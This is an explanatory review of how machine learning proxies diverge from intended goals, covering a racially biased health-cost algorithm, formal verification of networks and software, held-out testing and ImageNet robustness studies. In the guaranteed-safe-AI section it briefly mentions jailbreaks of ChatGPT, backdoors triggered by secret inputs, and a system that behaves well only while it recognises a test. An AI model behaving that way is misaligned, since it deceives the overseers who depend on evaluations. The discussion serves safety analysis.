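# Testing whether a machine learning system's measured target matches its intended goal

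## The intended concept and the proxy that stands in for it

A machine learning system is a computer program that learns its behaviour from patterns in data rather than following rules somebody wrote. People build these systems for purposes such as finding the patients who most need help or grading essays fairly. That purpose is the system's *intended concept*, which social scientists call a construct. Training requires a recorded, countable quantity to stand in for the intended concept, such as last year's medical bills or the mark a teacher gave. This quantity is the *proxy*. A system can do very well on its proxy and still fail at its intended concept. That difference is *the gap*, and ordinary testing can miss it because testers often score the system against the same proxy it trained on.

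### From labels to a score

In supervised learning, a system learns from examples that come with answers attached. *Addressing Threats to Validity in Supervised Machine Learning* (Anglin, 2025) describes the routine for automatic essay graders, a simple case. Researchers ask people to rate student essays for quality. Each rating is a *label*, the answer the system must learn to predict. The researchers randomly split the rated essays into two parts. The system learns a relationship between features of the text and the ratings from one part, and the researchers then run it on the other to measure how closely its ratings match the human ones. This is a *held-out test*. If the match is close, a school may start using the grader. When many teams score their systems on one fixed set of tasks with one scoring rule, that set is a *benchmark*.

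The school wanted a judgement of writing quality, but measurable proxies replace it at several steps. First, the graders' rating stands in for quality. The system's prediction then stands in for the rating, and at best, as Anglin notes, the system learns to copy the human graders. Agreement with the graders on the held-out essays stands in for accuracy on the essays that next year's students will write. Finally, a correct grade stands in for whatever the school hoped grading would achieve, presumably students who write better.

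Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, write Y\* for the outcome that decision-makers care about and Y for the recorded proxy. Training looks for a function f whose prediction f(X), made from the inputs X, is close to Y. A held-out test estimates the average error against Y on new examples. Users want to know the average error against Y\*, but they can't compute it because Y\* is not in the data.

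Researchers still rely heavily on the held-out test. Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, read 200 papers from leading conferences on language processing and computer vision, and found that researchers typically tested on data from the same source as the training data. They distinguish evaluating a learner (the learning algorithm) from evaluating an application. A shared test set is a sensible way to compare two learners, but a hospital deciding whether to adopt a system needs to know what will happen when the system is used there.

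### Predicting cost to find need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial system used across the United States. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. Health systems use them to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointment slots. Places are limited because they are expensive.

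The system took in a year of insurance claims, covering age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored at or above the 97th percentile were automatically put forward for the programme, and doctors were prompted to consider it for patients who scored at or above the 55th.

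The researchers worked with records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. Unusually for outsiders, they had the system's inputs, its scores and its label, and they could link all of these to medical records. Their main test was calibration. A score R is calibrated across two groups for an outcome Y if patients with equal scores go on to have equal outcomes on average, whichever group they belong to:

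E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

The system roughly passes when Y is spending but fails when Y is illness. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, they cost $35,541 and $34,059. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, while white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

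Both results arise because Black patients generated $1,801 less spending a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles that insurance does not remove, such as transport and time off work, and to discrimination and mistrust between patients and doctors. Whatever the causes, a system that predicts spending accurately must, on average, rank Black patients below equally ill white patients, so a more accurate cost predictor would have had the same fault.

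To estimate how much this changed who got help, the researchers simulated a fairer cut-off. They swapped white patients just above the line with Black patients just below it wherever the Black patient was sicker, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those put forward automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swaps relied on illnesses that patients turned out to have, information that no system could have had when it assigned the scores. The simulation therefore gives a rough idea of the disparity's size, but a real replacement system should not be expected to raise the share that much.

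Doctors did little to correct the ranking. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Chance could easily explain that difference, according to the researchers' significance test.

The cleanest evidence comes from changing the label. The researchers trained three new predictors that differed only in their labels, using a random two-thirds of their data, and tested them on the remaining third. The table covers the patients each predictor placed at or above the 97th percentile.

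| Label used in training | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The predictors differ by less than five percentage points on the first two measures, so someone choosing between them on accuracy might well see little reason to prefer one. But one race's share of the group nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom.

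The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own national data on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same pattern. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with equal scores. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer kept the inputs and the training process but replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

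There were reasons for choosing cost as the label. The programme aimed partly to save money, sick people do cost more on average, and insurers already hold the data. The Society of Actuaries had compared the ten most widely used systems, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. Because this benchmark shared the systems' flaw of using cost as the target, no improvement in score could have exposed the problem.

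### Three separate gaps

The label can differ from the concept, as cost differs from need. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, define label bias as systematic error in the recorded outcome. Random errors tend to cancel out over many examples, but adding records does not remove an error that always runs in the same direction for the same people. Adding more kinds of information can even make a model worse at its intended goal. Using a synthetic version of the hospital's data, they trained one cost predictor on 150 inputs and another on 128 of them, leaving out past spending and demographics. At every programme size they tried, the model with fewer inputs found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases.

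The same problem occurs outside health care, and Coston (2026) describes examples in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*. St George's Medical School in London trained an admissions system on its own past decisions, and the system learned to screen out women and racial minorities. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions wanted to catch fraud but used any inaccuracy in a benefit claim as the proxy, including honest mistakes. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, consider this kind of bias harder to detect than others. That seems right, since the hospital's system looked fair on the quantity it was built to predict.

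A different problem arises when the test cases differ from the cases the system handles in use, which machine learning researchers call *distribution shift*. The developers of the commercial system trained it on national data, and its cost predictions remained fairly accurate for both groups at one hospital. But every patient in the study had insurance, so the results don't show how the score would perform for people without it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the term selection bias for data that differ systematically from the full population in this way.

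Using a system also changes the records used to evaluate it. Guerdan and colleagues explain that data contain the outcome only for the action somebody took. If a high risk score leads to nurse visits that keep a patient out of hospital, the records show a healthy patient with low costs, and the score looks like a mistake. Obermeyer and colleagues had to run extra checks to rule out a large effect of this kind before trusting their health measures.

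A correct output can also fail to produce a good outcome. Even if a system ranked patients perfectly by need, those at the top might not benefit most from extra care, because somebody can be very ill in ways that a care programme does not help. Health systems assume that the neediest patients will benefit most, and Obermeyer and colleagues explicitly call this an assumption.

A randomised trial in Camden, New Jersey shows how badly that assumption can fail. *Health Care Hotspotting* (Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) evaluated a different programme, which sent nurses and social workers to patients with repeated hospital stays and at least two chronic conditions. By most measures of need, these were the right people to pick. The researchers randomly assigned 800 of them to the programme or to usual care. Within 180 days of discharge, 62.3% of the programme group were back in hospital,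 compared with 61.7% of the control group. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the programme would have appeared to cause a 38-point fall in admissions, but the control group's admissions fell by a similar amount, since people chosen at an unusually bad moment tend to improve anyway.

The trial does not prove that the programme was useless, because its margin of error leaves room for a drop in readmissions of about six percentage points. In *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*, Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the trial's data and found fewer readmissions at 30 and 90 days among patients who participated more. The trial did not randomise how much each patient participated, so this finding relies on statistical adjustment and is weaker evidence than the trial's main comparison.

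### Verification and validation

A *specification* is a precise mathematical statement of what a system must do, and *verification* means showing, usually by proof, that the system satisfies it. If a regulator had required that the health score never depend on a patient's recorded race, the proof would take one line. Race is not an input, so changing it cannot change the output. The proof would be correct, but Black patients would still have to be sicker than white patients, on average, to reach the cut-off.

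*Validation* means showing that the specification or the measure is right for its purpose. Equal spending at equal scores and equal illness at equal scores are the same formula with a different variable, so the algebra gives no reason to prefer either. They differ in practice because of the $1,801 a year difference in cost between equally ill patients, which is a fact about particular patients and hospitals at a particular time. If equally ill people had cost the same to treat, the same code with the same label might have been fine. The researchers discovered the difference by checking diagnoses and laboratory results, which were not part of the label. Validation is therefore an empirical question, and its answer may hold in one country and fail in another, or stop holding later.

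A validity check also depends on naming the concept first. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional check would have accepted cost because it reliably measures how much care people use. That may be true if the checker set out to measure use. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the score with illness, and it failed that check.

### Four views of what to do

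One response is to write better specifications and prove that systems meet them, since a proof covers every case within its terms, including those nobody tested. Much of machine learning relies instead on held-out tests and ever larger datasets. People trained in measurement want evidence of *construct validity*, meaning evidence that a score measures the intended concept, before anyone relies on the score. Others take an approach closer to medicine and would run a *field trial*, in which real users are given the system, at random where possible, and their outcomes are counted.

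These views overlap, and a careful developer might use all four. They differ on what each kind of evidence can establish, including whether a proof can show that a specification matches what its writers meant, which errors more data removes, and whether a specially designed test can find the gap before release. They also differ on whether test scores predict results in use and whether a good proxy stays good once developers start training systems on it.

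## The case for specification and proof

A test shows what a system does on the inputs someone tried, while a proof covers every input the specification describes. This difference matters more as systems grow. A program with 100 yes-or-no inputs has about 10³⁰ possible input combinations, and testing them all at a billion per second would take roughly 40 trillion years. A proof can cover all of them at once, sometimes in a few lines.

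### From a specification to a checked proof

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) lists three things a verifier needs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property that the system must have. The verifier determines whether the property holds. If it doesn't, the verifier usually produces a counterexample, a case in which the property fails.

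Suppose a programmer wants to verify a program that sorts lists of numbers. The specification might require that, for every input list, the output contains the same numbers in ascending order. The programmer then needs a mathematical model of what each instruction does, plus assumptions about the system the program runs on, such as that memory keeps whatever the program stores there. The proof shows, step by step, that the specification follows from the model and these assumptions. To cover lists of every length, it might show that the program handles an empty list correctly, and that if it handles every list of n numbers correctly, it also handles every list of n + 1.

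People make mistakes in long proofs, so a machine can be used to check the proofs. In a proof assistant such as Lean, Coq or Isabelle, the author writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel accepts it only if every step follows the rules. Anyone who trusts the kernel can accept the proof regardless of who wrote it. Lean's developers note that other programmers have written independent kernels for it, and that a disagreement between two kernels exposes a bug.

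### Pushing an interval through a network

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, or neurons, each of which adds up weighted inputs and passes on a result. Take a network with one input x, two neurons and one output y:

h₁ = max(0, x + 1)

h₂ = max(0, x − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5

Suppose a positive y means "refer the patient". A nurse measures x = 1, which gives y = 1.5, but the instrument can be off by up to 0.5 in either direction. Could an error of that size reverse the decision?

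The true x lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so h₁ lies between 1.5 and 2.5. Since x − 1 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and the neuron replaces negative values with zero, h₂ lies between 0 and 0.5. Combining the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂ gives a lower bound on y of 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. This is above zero, so a few additions prove that no error within the range can change the sign, even though the range contains infinitely many inputs.

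Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the general rule for a layer with weights W and constants b. If its inputs lie between l and u, its outputs (before the neurons cut off negative values) lie between

W⁺l + W⁻u + b and W⁺u + W⁻l + b

where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones.

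The rule can be too cautious. If the instrument can be off by 1, the rule gives a lowest y of −0.5, which proves nothing. But no actual input produces that value, because h₁ is smallest at x = 0 and h₂ is largest at x = 2. Splitting the range in half solves the problem.

| Range of x | h₁ | h₂ | y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 2 | Proved |
| 0 to 2 | 1 to 3 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 2.5 | Undecided |
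| 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Proved |
| 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 2.5 | Proved |

With a possible error of 2, no amount of cutting would help, because x = −1 gives y = −0.5, which is a counterexample.

A method is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved, and *complete* if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Interval arithmetic alone is sound but incomplete. Adding repeated cuts makes it complete, but each cut can double the work. Vorobyov and Ilyushin cite a proof that the problem is NP-complete for networks of this kind, so every known complete method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

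### How large a network researchers can verify

Most such proofs concern *local robustness*, which means that a network gives every input within a distance ε of an input x₀ the same label it gives x₀. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools did on such problems. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The winning tool proved all 18 properties set for this network, which covered changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image.

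Verification can also be difficult for reasons other than size. On a set of 60 deliberately hard robustness problems, the best tool settled 38. Another set used transformers, the type of network behind language models, with only two or three layers and under 80,000 parameters because transformers are hard to verify. Outside the contest, *Veriphi* (2026) describes an attempt to verify a 105.8-million-parameter model that plans aerospace logistics for Airbus. The attempt proved the model robust to 5% changes in the problem data on four of the ten problems sampled.

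Some specifications go beyond robustness. The contest included 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions, and three tools settled all 186 questions about them, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Other problems required monotonicity, meaning that a larger input never produces a smaller output. A hospital could similarly require that adding a chronic illness to a patient's record never lowers their score. That would rule out some absurd rankings, but a score that predicts cost instead of need could still pass.

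These results also deserve less trust than a proof that Lean's kernel has accepted. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a required counterexample. The organisers hope to eventually make the tools output proofs that a separate program can check.

Proofs about all inputs remain far out of reach for large language models. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten pieces, and a verifier that can only query the model may have to try them all. The paper concludes that practical verification must restrict the inputs to a set whose structure a verifier can exploit.

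### Guaranteed safe AI

A developer who cannot verify a whole model may still be able to verify what it produces before anyone acts on it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, build a general proposal that allows for this. It has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
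- A *verifier* produces a guarantee, open to audit, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

One example is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification requires the system to reject sequences that could help someone make a pathogen, and the world model relates molecular structure to disease. The verifier must show that the risk from an accepted sequence stays below a set limit.

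Without a world model, a verifier can prove things about a system's outputs but not about their effects in the world. For the patient score, a world model would have to describe how illness leads to medical bills, and anyone writing that description would have had a reason to ask whether it is the same for Black and white patients. Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every safety argument depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit so that others can challenge them.

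The guarantee can be a probability. If the world model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a system that is provably safe within the model will stay safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this bound is about 90% over 100 steps but only 14% over 2,000, so even a correct proof gives a weak guarantee if the world model is poor.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that when failure could be catastrophic, developers should have to show that a system is safe, and that finding no problems in testing does not show this. Testers spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a behaviour that only a secret input triggers, and use cryptography to make it very hard to detect. A capable system might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts.

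Even a long run of successes is weaker evidence than it looks. A self-driving car that fails on average once per million miles has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without a failure. Testers would need about three million miles without a failure to be 95% confident that the car fails less often than that. Dalrymple and colleagues are therefore too generous when they suggest that a car that covers a million miles safely probably fails less than once per million miles. They also point out that the estimate holds only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they get used to them.

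One argument for specification and proof is based on a comparison between AI and bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. The bridge record supports calculating from a well-tested theory, which is a looser standard than formal proof. AI developers do not yet have a comparable theory of how their systems affect people.

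### When nobody can write the specification

Seshia and colleagues consider the part of a self-driving car that tells people apart from other objects. A formal specification would have to define, in terms of pixel values, which images contain a person. Developers train networks on labelled pictures largely because nobody can write such a definition. It is surely no easier to define "needs extra care" in terms of insurance codes.

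Seshia and colleagues propose specifying the behaviour of the whole car. The requirement that it keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves is easy to write down and does not refer to image recognition. But a proof would still need assumptions about when the sensors miss a pedestrian, so some of the difficulty moves from writing the specification to modelling the car and its surroundings. They therefore want designers to choose assumptions that the car can check as it drives.

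Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with "harm". They note that developers can often find a measurable proxy for harm, but that the proxy may stop tracking harm once a powerful system optimises for it. They conclude that the specification may have to be extremely accurate. They expect earlier success with narrower goals, such as building a computer and proving that nobody can log in to it without the right credentials.

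### The record in ordinary software

Conventional programs are easier to specify, and some have been proved correct. One is the microkernel seL4. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives seL4's size in 2009 as 8,700 lines of C. Proving it correct took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, or 23 lines of proof and half a day's work for each line of code. The version for multi-core processors remains unverified, according to the blog post *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*

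Some of the best evidence that proofs prevent real errors comes from testing. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor. The developers of CompCert, a C compiler, proved much of it correct. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) built a tool that writes random C programs, ran each program through several compilers and compared the results. Each valid program had only one correct result, so any disagreement meant that at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 new bugs to 11 development teams, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code at some point.

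CompCert also had bugs, but they lay outside what the proofs covered. Six were in the unverified front end, the part that first processes the source code. Two more made the compiler produce PowerPC instructions containing numbers too large for the space available. The proof did not rule these out because CompCert's mathematical model of the processor left out the size limit. The next program in the chain detected the error.

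Yang and colleagues found bugs in the middle part of every compiler except CompCert, where code is rearranged to make it faster. CompCert's main developer responded to the early bug reports by extending the proofs to more of the front end. By early 2011, after about six processor-years of testing, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which they could find no wrong-code errors. The result does not cover some features of C, including floating-point numbers and recursion, because their random programs left them out.

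This is strong evidence that proof works where a good specification exists. The C language has a published standard that defines what most programs mean, and CompCert's developers could turn it into mathematics, but hospitals have no such standard for medical need. Even with the C standard, confidence in CompCert depends on whether its formal descriptions of C and of the processor are right, as Regehr, a member of the testing team, later wrote on a blog.

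### Proofs written by AI

The labour that seL4 required kept verification rare for decades, and AI has started to remove that obstacle. Proof suits automation by unreliable systems unusually well because the proof assistant's kernel rejects a faulty proof no matter what wrote it. Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would bring verification into the mainstream for this reason. By July 2026, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) had reported that Claude Code, a general programming assistant, could write complete Coq proofs and outperform systems built for the task.

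AI can greatly reduce the labour of verification. Lean's developers report that the computer scientist Ilya Sergey verified a safety checker for Move, a language for financial contracts, with an AI model handling the routine parts. The 39,000 lines took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Sergey still had to supply the new proof strategies. In Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, AI models produced verified translations of 97% of the 1,276 statements in a logic textbook without human help. The company estimates that the verification alone would have taken about two and a half person-years. It could generate the specifications automatically because each translation only had to match an existing statement, an advantage that most projects lack.

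Companies already use some verified components. Amazon, for instance, protects privacy by adding random noise to data with a library verified in Lean. But most programmers still write code without proofs. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) attributes this to the effort of writing verified code.

As proofs get easier to produce, the specification takes up more of the human effort. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) describes this change in one project. When the project began, language models invented nonexistent theorems and left gaps in proofs they couldn't finish. In a later revision, an AI agent wrote several of the main proofs, and Lean's kernel checked them all. According to the paper, the human reviewer's remaining job is to check that the theorems express the intended properties.

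## The case for held-out tests and larger datasets

Most machine learning projects have no formal specification that a system could be proved to meet. Their developers rely instead on the statistical argument that a system that does well on enough examples not used in training will do about as well on further examples from the same source. Many also believe that if the training data is broad enough, the system will rarely be given a case unlike any in it. They conclude that broad data and properly run held-out tests close most of the gap between the measured target and the intended goal that matters in practice. This approach doesn't require anyone to define "needs extra care" mathematically or to understand how the system reaches its answers.

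### The margin of error on a held-out score

Suppose a system gets 83% of 10,000 test cases right. Its true accuracy is the share it would get right over an endless supply of cases from the same source. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far apart the two figures are likely to be. For n test cases and a margin t,

P(|test accuracy − true accuracy| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

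For 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for t:

t = √(ln 40 / 2n) = √(3.689 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0136

The true accuracy is therefore within about 1.4 percentage points of 83%, with 95% confidence. The formula contains the number of test cases and nothing about the system, so the margin is the same for a network with a trillion parameters as for a rule with two parameters, even though size is a serious obstacle to verification.

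The bound is also conservative. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) use an exact calculation for right-or-wrong answers and get a margin of at most 1 point for 10,000 cases. With only 100 cases, Hoeffding's margin is 13.6 points, and halving any margin takes four times as many cases. Testing many systems on the same cases widens the margin only slightly, as long as nobody designs the systems around the test. For the margin to hold for k systems at once, the 40 in the formula becomes 40k, so testing 1,000 systems on 10,000 cases raises it from 1.4 points to 2.3.

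*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out the assumptions behind this kind of estimate. The test cases must be independent of the system, so developers can't train on them or repeatedly adjust the system to raise its test score. The cases must also be independent draws from one fixed distribution, and the estimate applies only to future cases from that distribution. This assumption may fail when a hospital opens a clinic in another city. The margin also covers only agreement with the label, which for the patient score was cost.

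### Benchmarks as the "iron rule"

Machine learning researchers turned the held-out test into a competition. Freiesleben and Zezulka trace the practice to DARPA, the American defence research agency, which had spent years funding translation and vision research that made grand promises, and needed a way to tell whether anyone was making progress. In the late 1980s, DARPA began setting researchers a shared task with public training data and scoring their systems on unseen examples. A new method earns acceptance largely by beating the best score so far, a rule that Freiesleben and Zezulka call the "iron rule", taking the phrase from computer scientist Moritz Hardt's book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025).

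Hardt describes the method in an article of the same name for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems: let people use the training set however they like, and rank the results on the test set. Hardt is puzzled that this worked. A careful statistician would keep the test set secret, but researchers put their test sets online and spent years tuning systems against them, which breaks the independence that the error bound requires.

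Hardt accepts most of the usual complaints about benchmarks and agrees that scores do not carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one. But the order of the systems often does, so Hardt considers rankings the main thing benchmarks contribute to science. A researcher can use a ranking to pick the better of two methods without knowing how often either will be right.

### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

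The best-known evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs that drove progress in computer vision through the 2010s. Each photograph has one label from a list of 1,000 classes. Recht and colleagues recreated its test set with new photographs. They collected pictures uploaded in a similar period to Flickr, the photo-sharing site that supplied much of the original, and paid online workers to choose the ones that matched each class. They then tested classifiers from the past decade on 10,000 new images.

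| Classifier | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 points, about eight times the Hoeffding margin or more, so chance in which images were sampled cannot explain the drop. The newest classifiers gained slightly more on the new images than on the old ones, with each extra point on the original test corresponding to about 1.1 extra points on the new one. If years of tuning against the old test set had caused the drop, these classifiers should have gained less on the new images, because they came after the most tuning. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that tuning could still have inflated every score by a similar amount.

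The researchers' preferred explanation is that the new images were slightly harder. To see how much the choice of images mattered, they made more versions of the test from the same pool of photographs. When they used the images that workers had most often matched to the class, accuracy was 2 points above the original. When they matched the original test's rate of agreement among workers, it was 12 points below. They had checked the labels in both versions. This 14-point difference is about as large as the range in accuracy among the convolutional networks (the standard design for image recognition) that came after AlexNet, so a figure such as "83% on ImageNet" means little without a description of how the test images were chosen.

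Recht and colleagues also offer a simple model of how scores can fall while the order survives. Give each image a difficulty τ and each classifier a skill s, and let the chance of a correct answer be Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

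This rises with skill for any μ and σ. With σ = 1 and μ = 0, classifiers with skills of 1 and 2 score 76% and 92%. If a harder test raises μ to 0.5, they score 64% and 86%. The weaker classifier's score drops more, but the order stays the same.

The model assumes that all classifiers share one scale of difficulty. If one classifier fails mostly on night scenes and another mostly on cluttered rooms, which one scores higher depends on the mix of pictures.

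Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, tested a much bigger change. They collected 1,000 images for each of 1,000 classes that are not in ImageNet and labeled them from web captions, with no human check. They then trained nine well-known network designs from scratch on this noisy collection. Accuracies ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the nine designs ranked in exactly the same order.

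That is striking, but the researchers had picked influential designs that marked a notable change, and such designs are more likely to stay in order than designs that perform almost equally well. They also retrained every network on the new data, so their result supports using ImageNet to choose which designs to build on. It is much less useful to a hospital that buys a finished system and runs it on unfamiliar patients.

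### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) provide evidence about finished systems in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and tested each on held-out data from the same source as its training data and on data from a different source. They then plotted the two accuracies against each other, stretching both axes so that a straight line could fit near 0% and 100%.

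In many cases, models' new scores fell almost exactly on a line when plotted against their old ones. The line's R², the share of the variation in new scores that it explains, was 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models on the rebuilt test. It was 0.984 for 162 models that classify satellite images, even though the new images came from later years and the researchers scored each model only on its worst region. The new scores were usually lower than the old ones, but they could be predicted from the line.

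This is probably the strongest argument for the statistical view. A developer who improves the ordinary held-out score can expect an improvement on other data too, without knowing in advance what that data will look like.

One exception to this pattern is Camelyon17, a dataset used to test whether models can detect tumour in small patches of tissue from breast cancer patients. Among models with 95% accuracy at the hospitals that supplied the training data, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and scanned the tissue, and the ordinary held-out score did not show which models would fail.

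Miller and colleagues can explain only some of the exceptions. When they added random noise to small photographs, the line fitted poorly, with an R² of 0.44. When they gave the noise the same statistical pattern as the photographs, R² rose to 0.93. This is a useful clue, but a hospital would still need data from the new site to know whether its case follows a line.

### What broader data adds

If most models sit on one line, a more robust model is one that sits above it. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, define *effective robustness* as

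ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is a model's accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the new one, and β gives the new accuracy that ordinary models with the same standard score achieve. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, Recht and colleagues' line predicts about 68.6% for a classifier that scores 80% on the original. One that actually gets 72% has an effective robustness of 3.4 points.

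Taori and colleagues measured this for 204 ImageNet models. Their tests included natural changes, such as household objects at odd angles, and artificial ones, such as blur. Most techniques designed for robustness did little against the natural changes. Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped with several of them, and the gains were small. One network trained on 11,000 classes of image gained 2.1 points of effective robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet test. Of two others trained on the same 300 million Google images, one gained 1.1 points and the other lost 0.2.

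Increasing the quantity of data alone did not lift models above the line. Taori and colleagues cut the number of training images by factors of up to 32, and Miller and colleagues trained models on 1% to 80% of another dataset. Accuracy fell with less data, but the models stayed on the same line. More data of the same kind therefore helps in a new setting by as much as the better standard score would predict, but it does not give the extra protection that ρ measures.

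CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, brought a much larger gain. CLIP models lost 6 points on the rebuilt test, compared with 12 for most ImageNet models. CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, so Fang, Ilharco and colleagues set out to separate the possible causes of the gain in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022).

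Researchers recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures, then trained one set of models on the pictures with these captions and another on the same pictures with the ordinary class labels. Both sets of models had about the same effective robustness, far below CLIP's, so the captions were not the cause of CLIP's robustness.

The researchers then trained a model on about 15 million Flickr images that had been collected more loosely, using captions only to find class names for about a ninth of them. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet, against 37.9% for a CLIP model that made full use of the captions, and its effective robustness was similar. Changing the wording of CLIP's prompts or using its training objective also made little difference, and robustness depended instead on which pictures the model had learned from.

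Fang and colleagues plausibly credit the greater variety of those pictures, but they compared different sources of images and did not increase variety in measured steps. The evidence that the source matters is therefore stronger than the evidence about why. CLIP's result also leaves half of the original drop, so it does not close "most of the gap". Because people had checked the labels in these tests, the studies concern unfamiliar pictures and don't address label errors that no amount of data would remove.

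### Breadth and rankings in language models

Language models are more recent than these image classifiers and give the best support for the claim that broad data leaves few cases truly new. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes how developers found that models steadily got better at predicting held-out text when their size, training text and computing power were increased together in the right proportions. Internet text contains political arguments, worked calculations and recalled facts, so a model that predicts it better also tends to improve at many tasks it wasn't specifically trained for.

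Breadth matters, but so does the choice of text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports gains from a method that scores documents by how closely they resemble benchmark questions and, by default, keeps only the top 10% of the text.

Rankings of language models have been less stable than rankings of image classifiers. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of models that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.52, so two benchmarks typically put about a quarter of the pairs in opposite orders.

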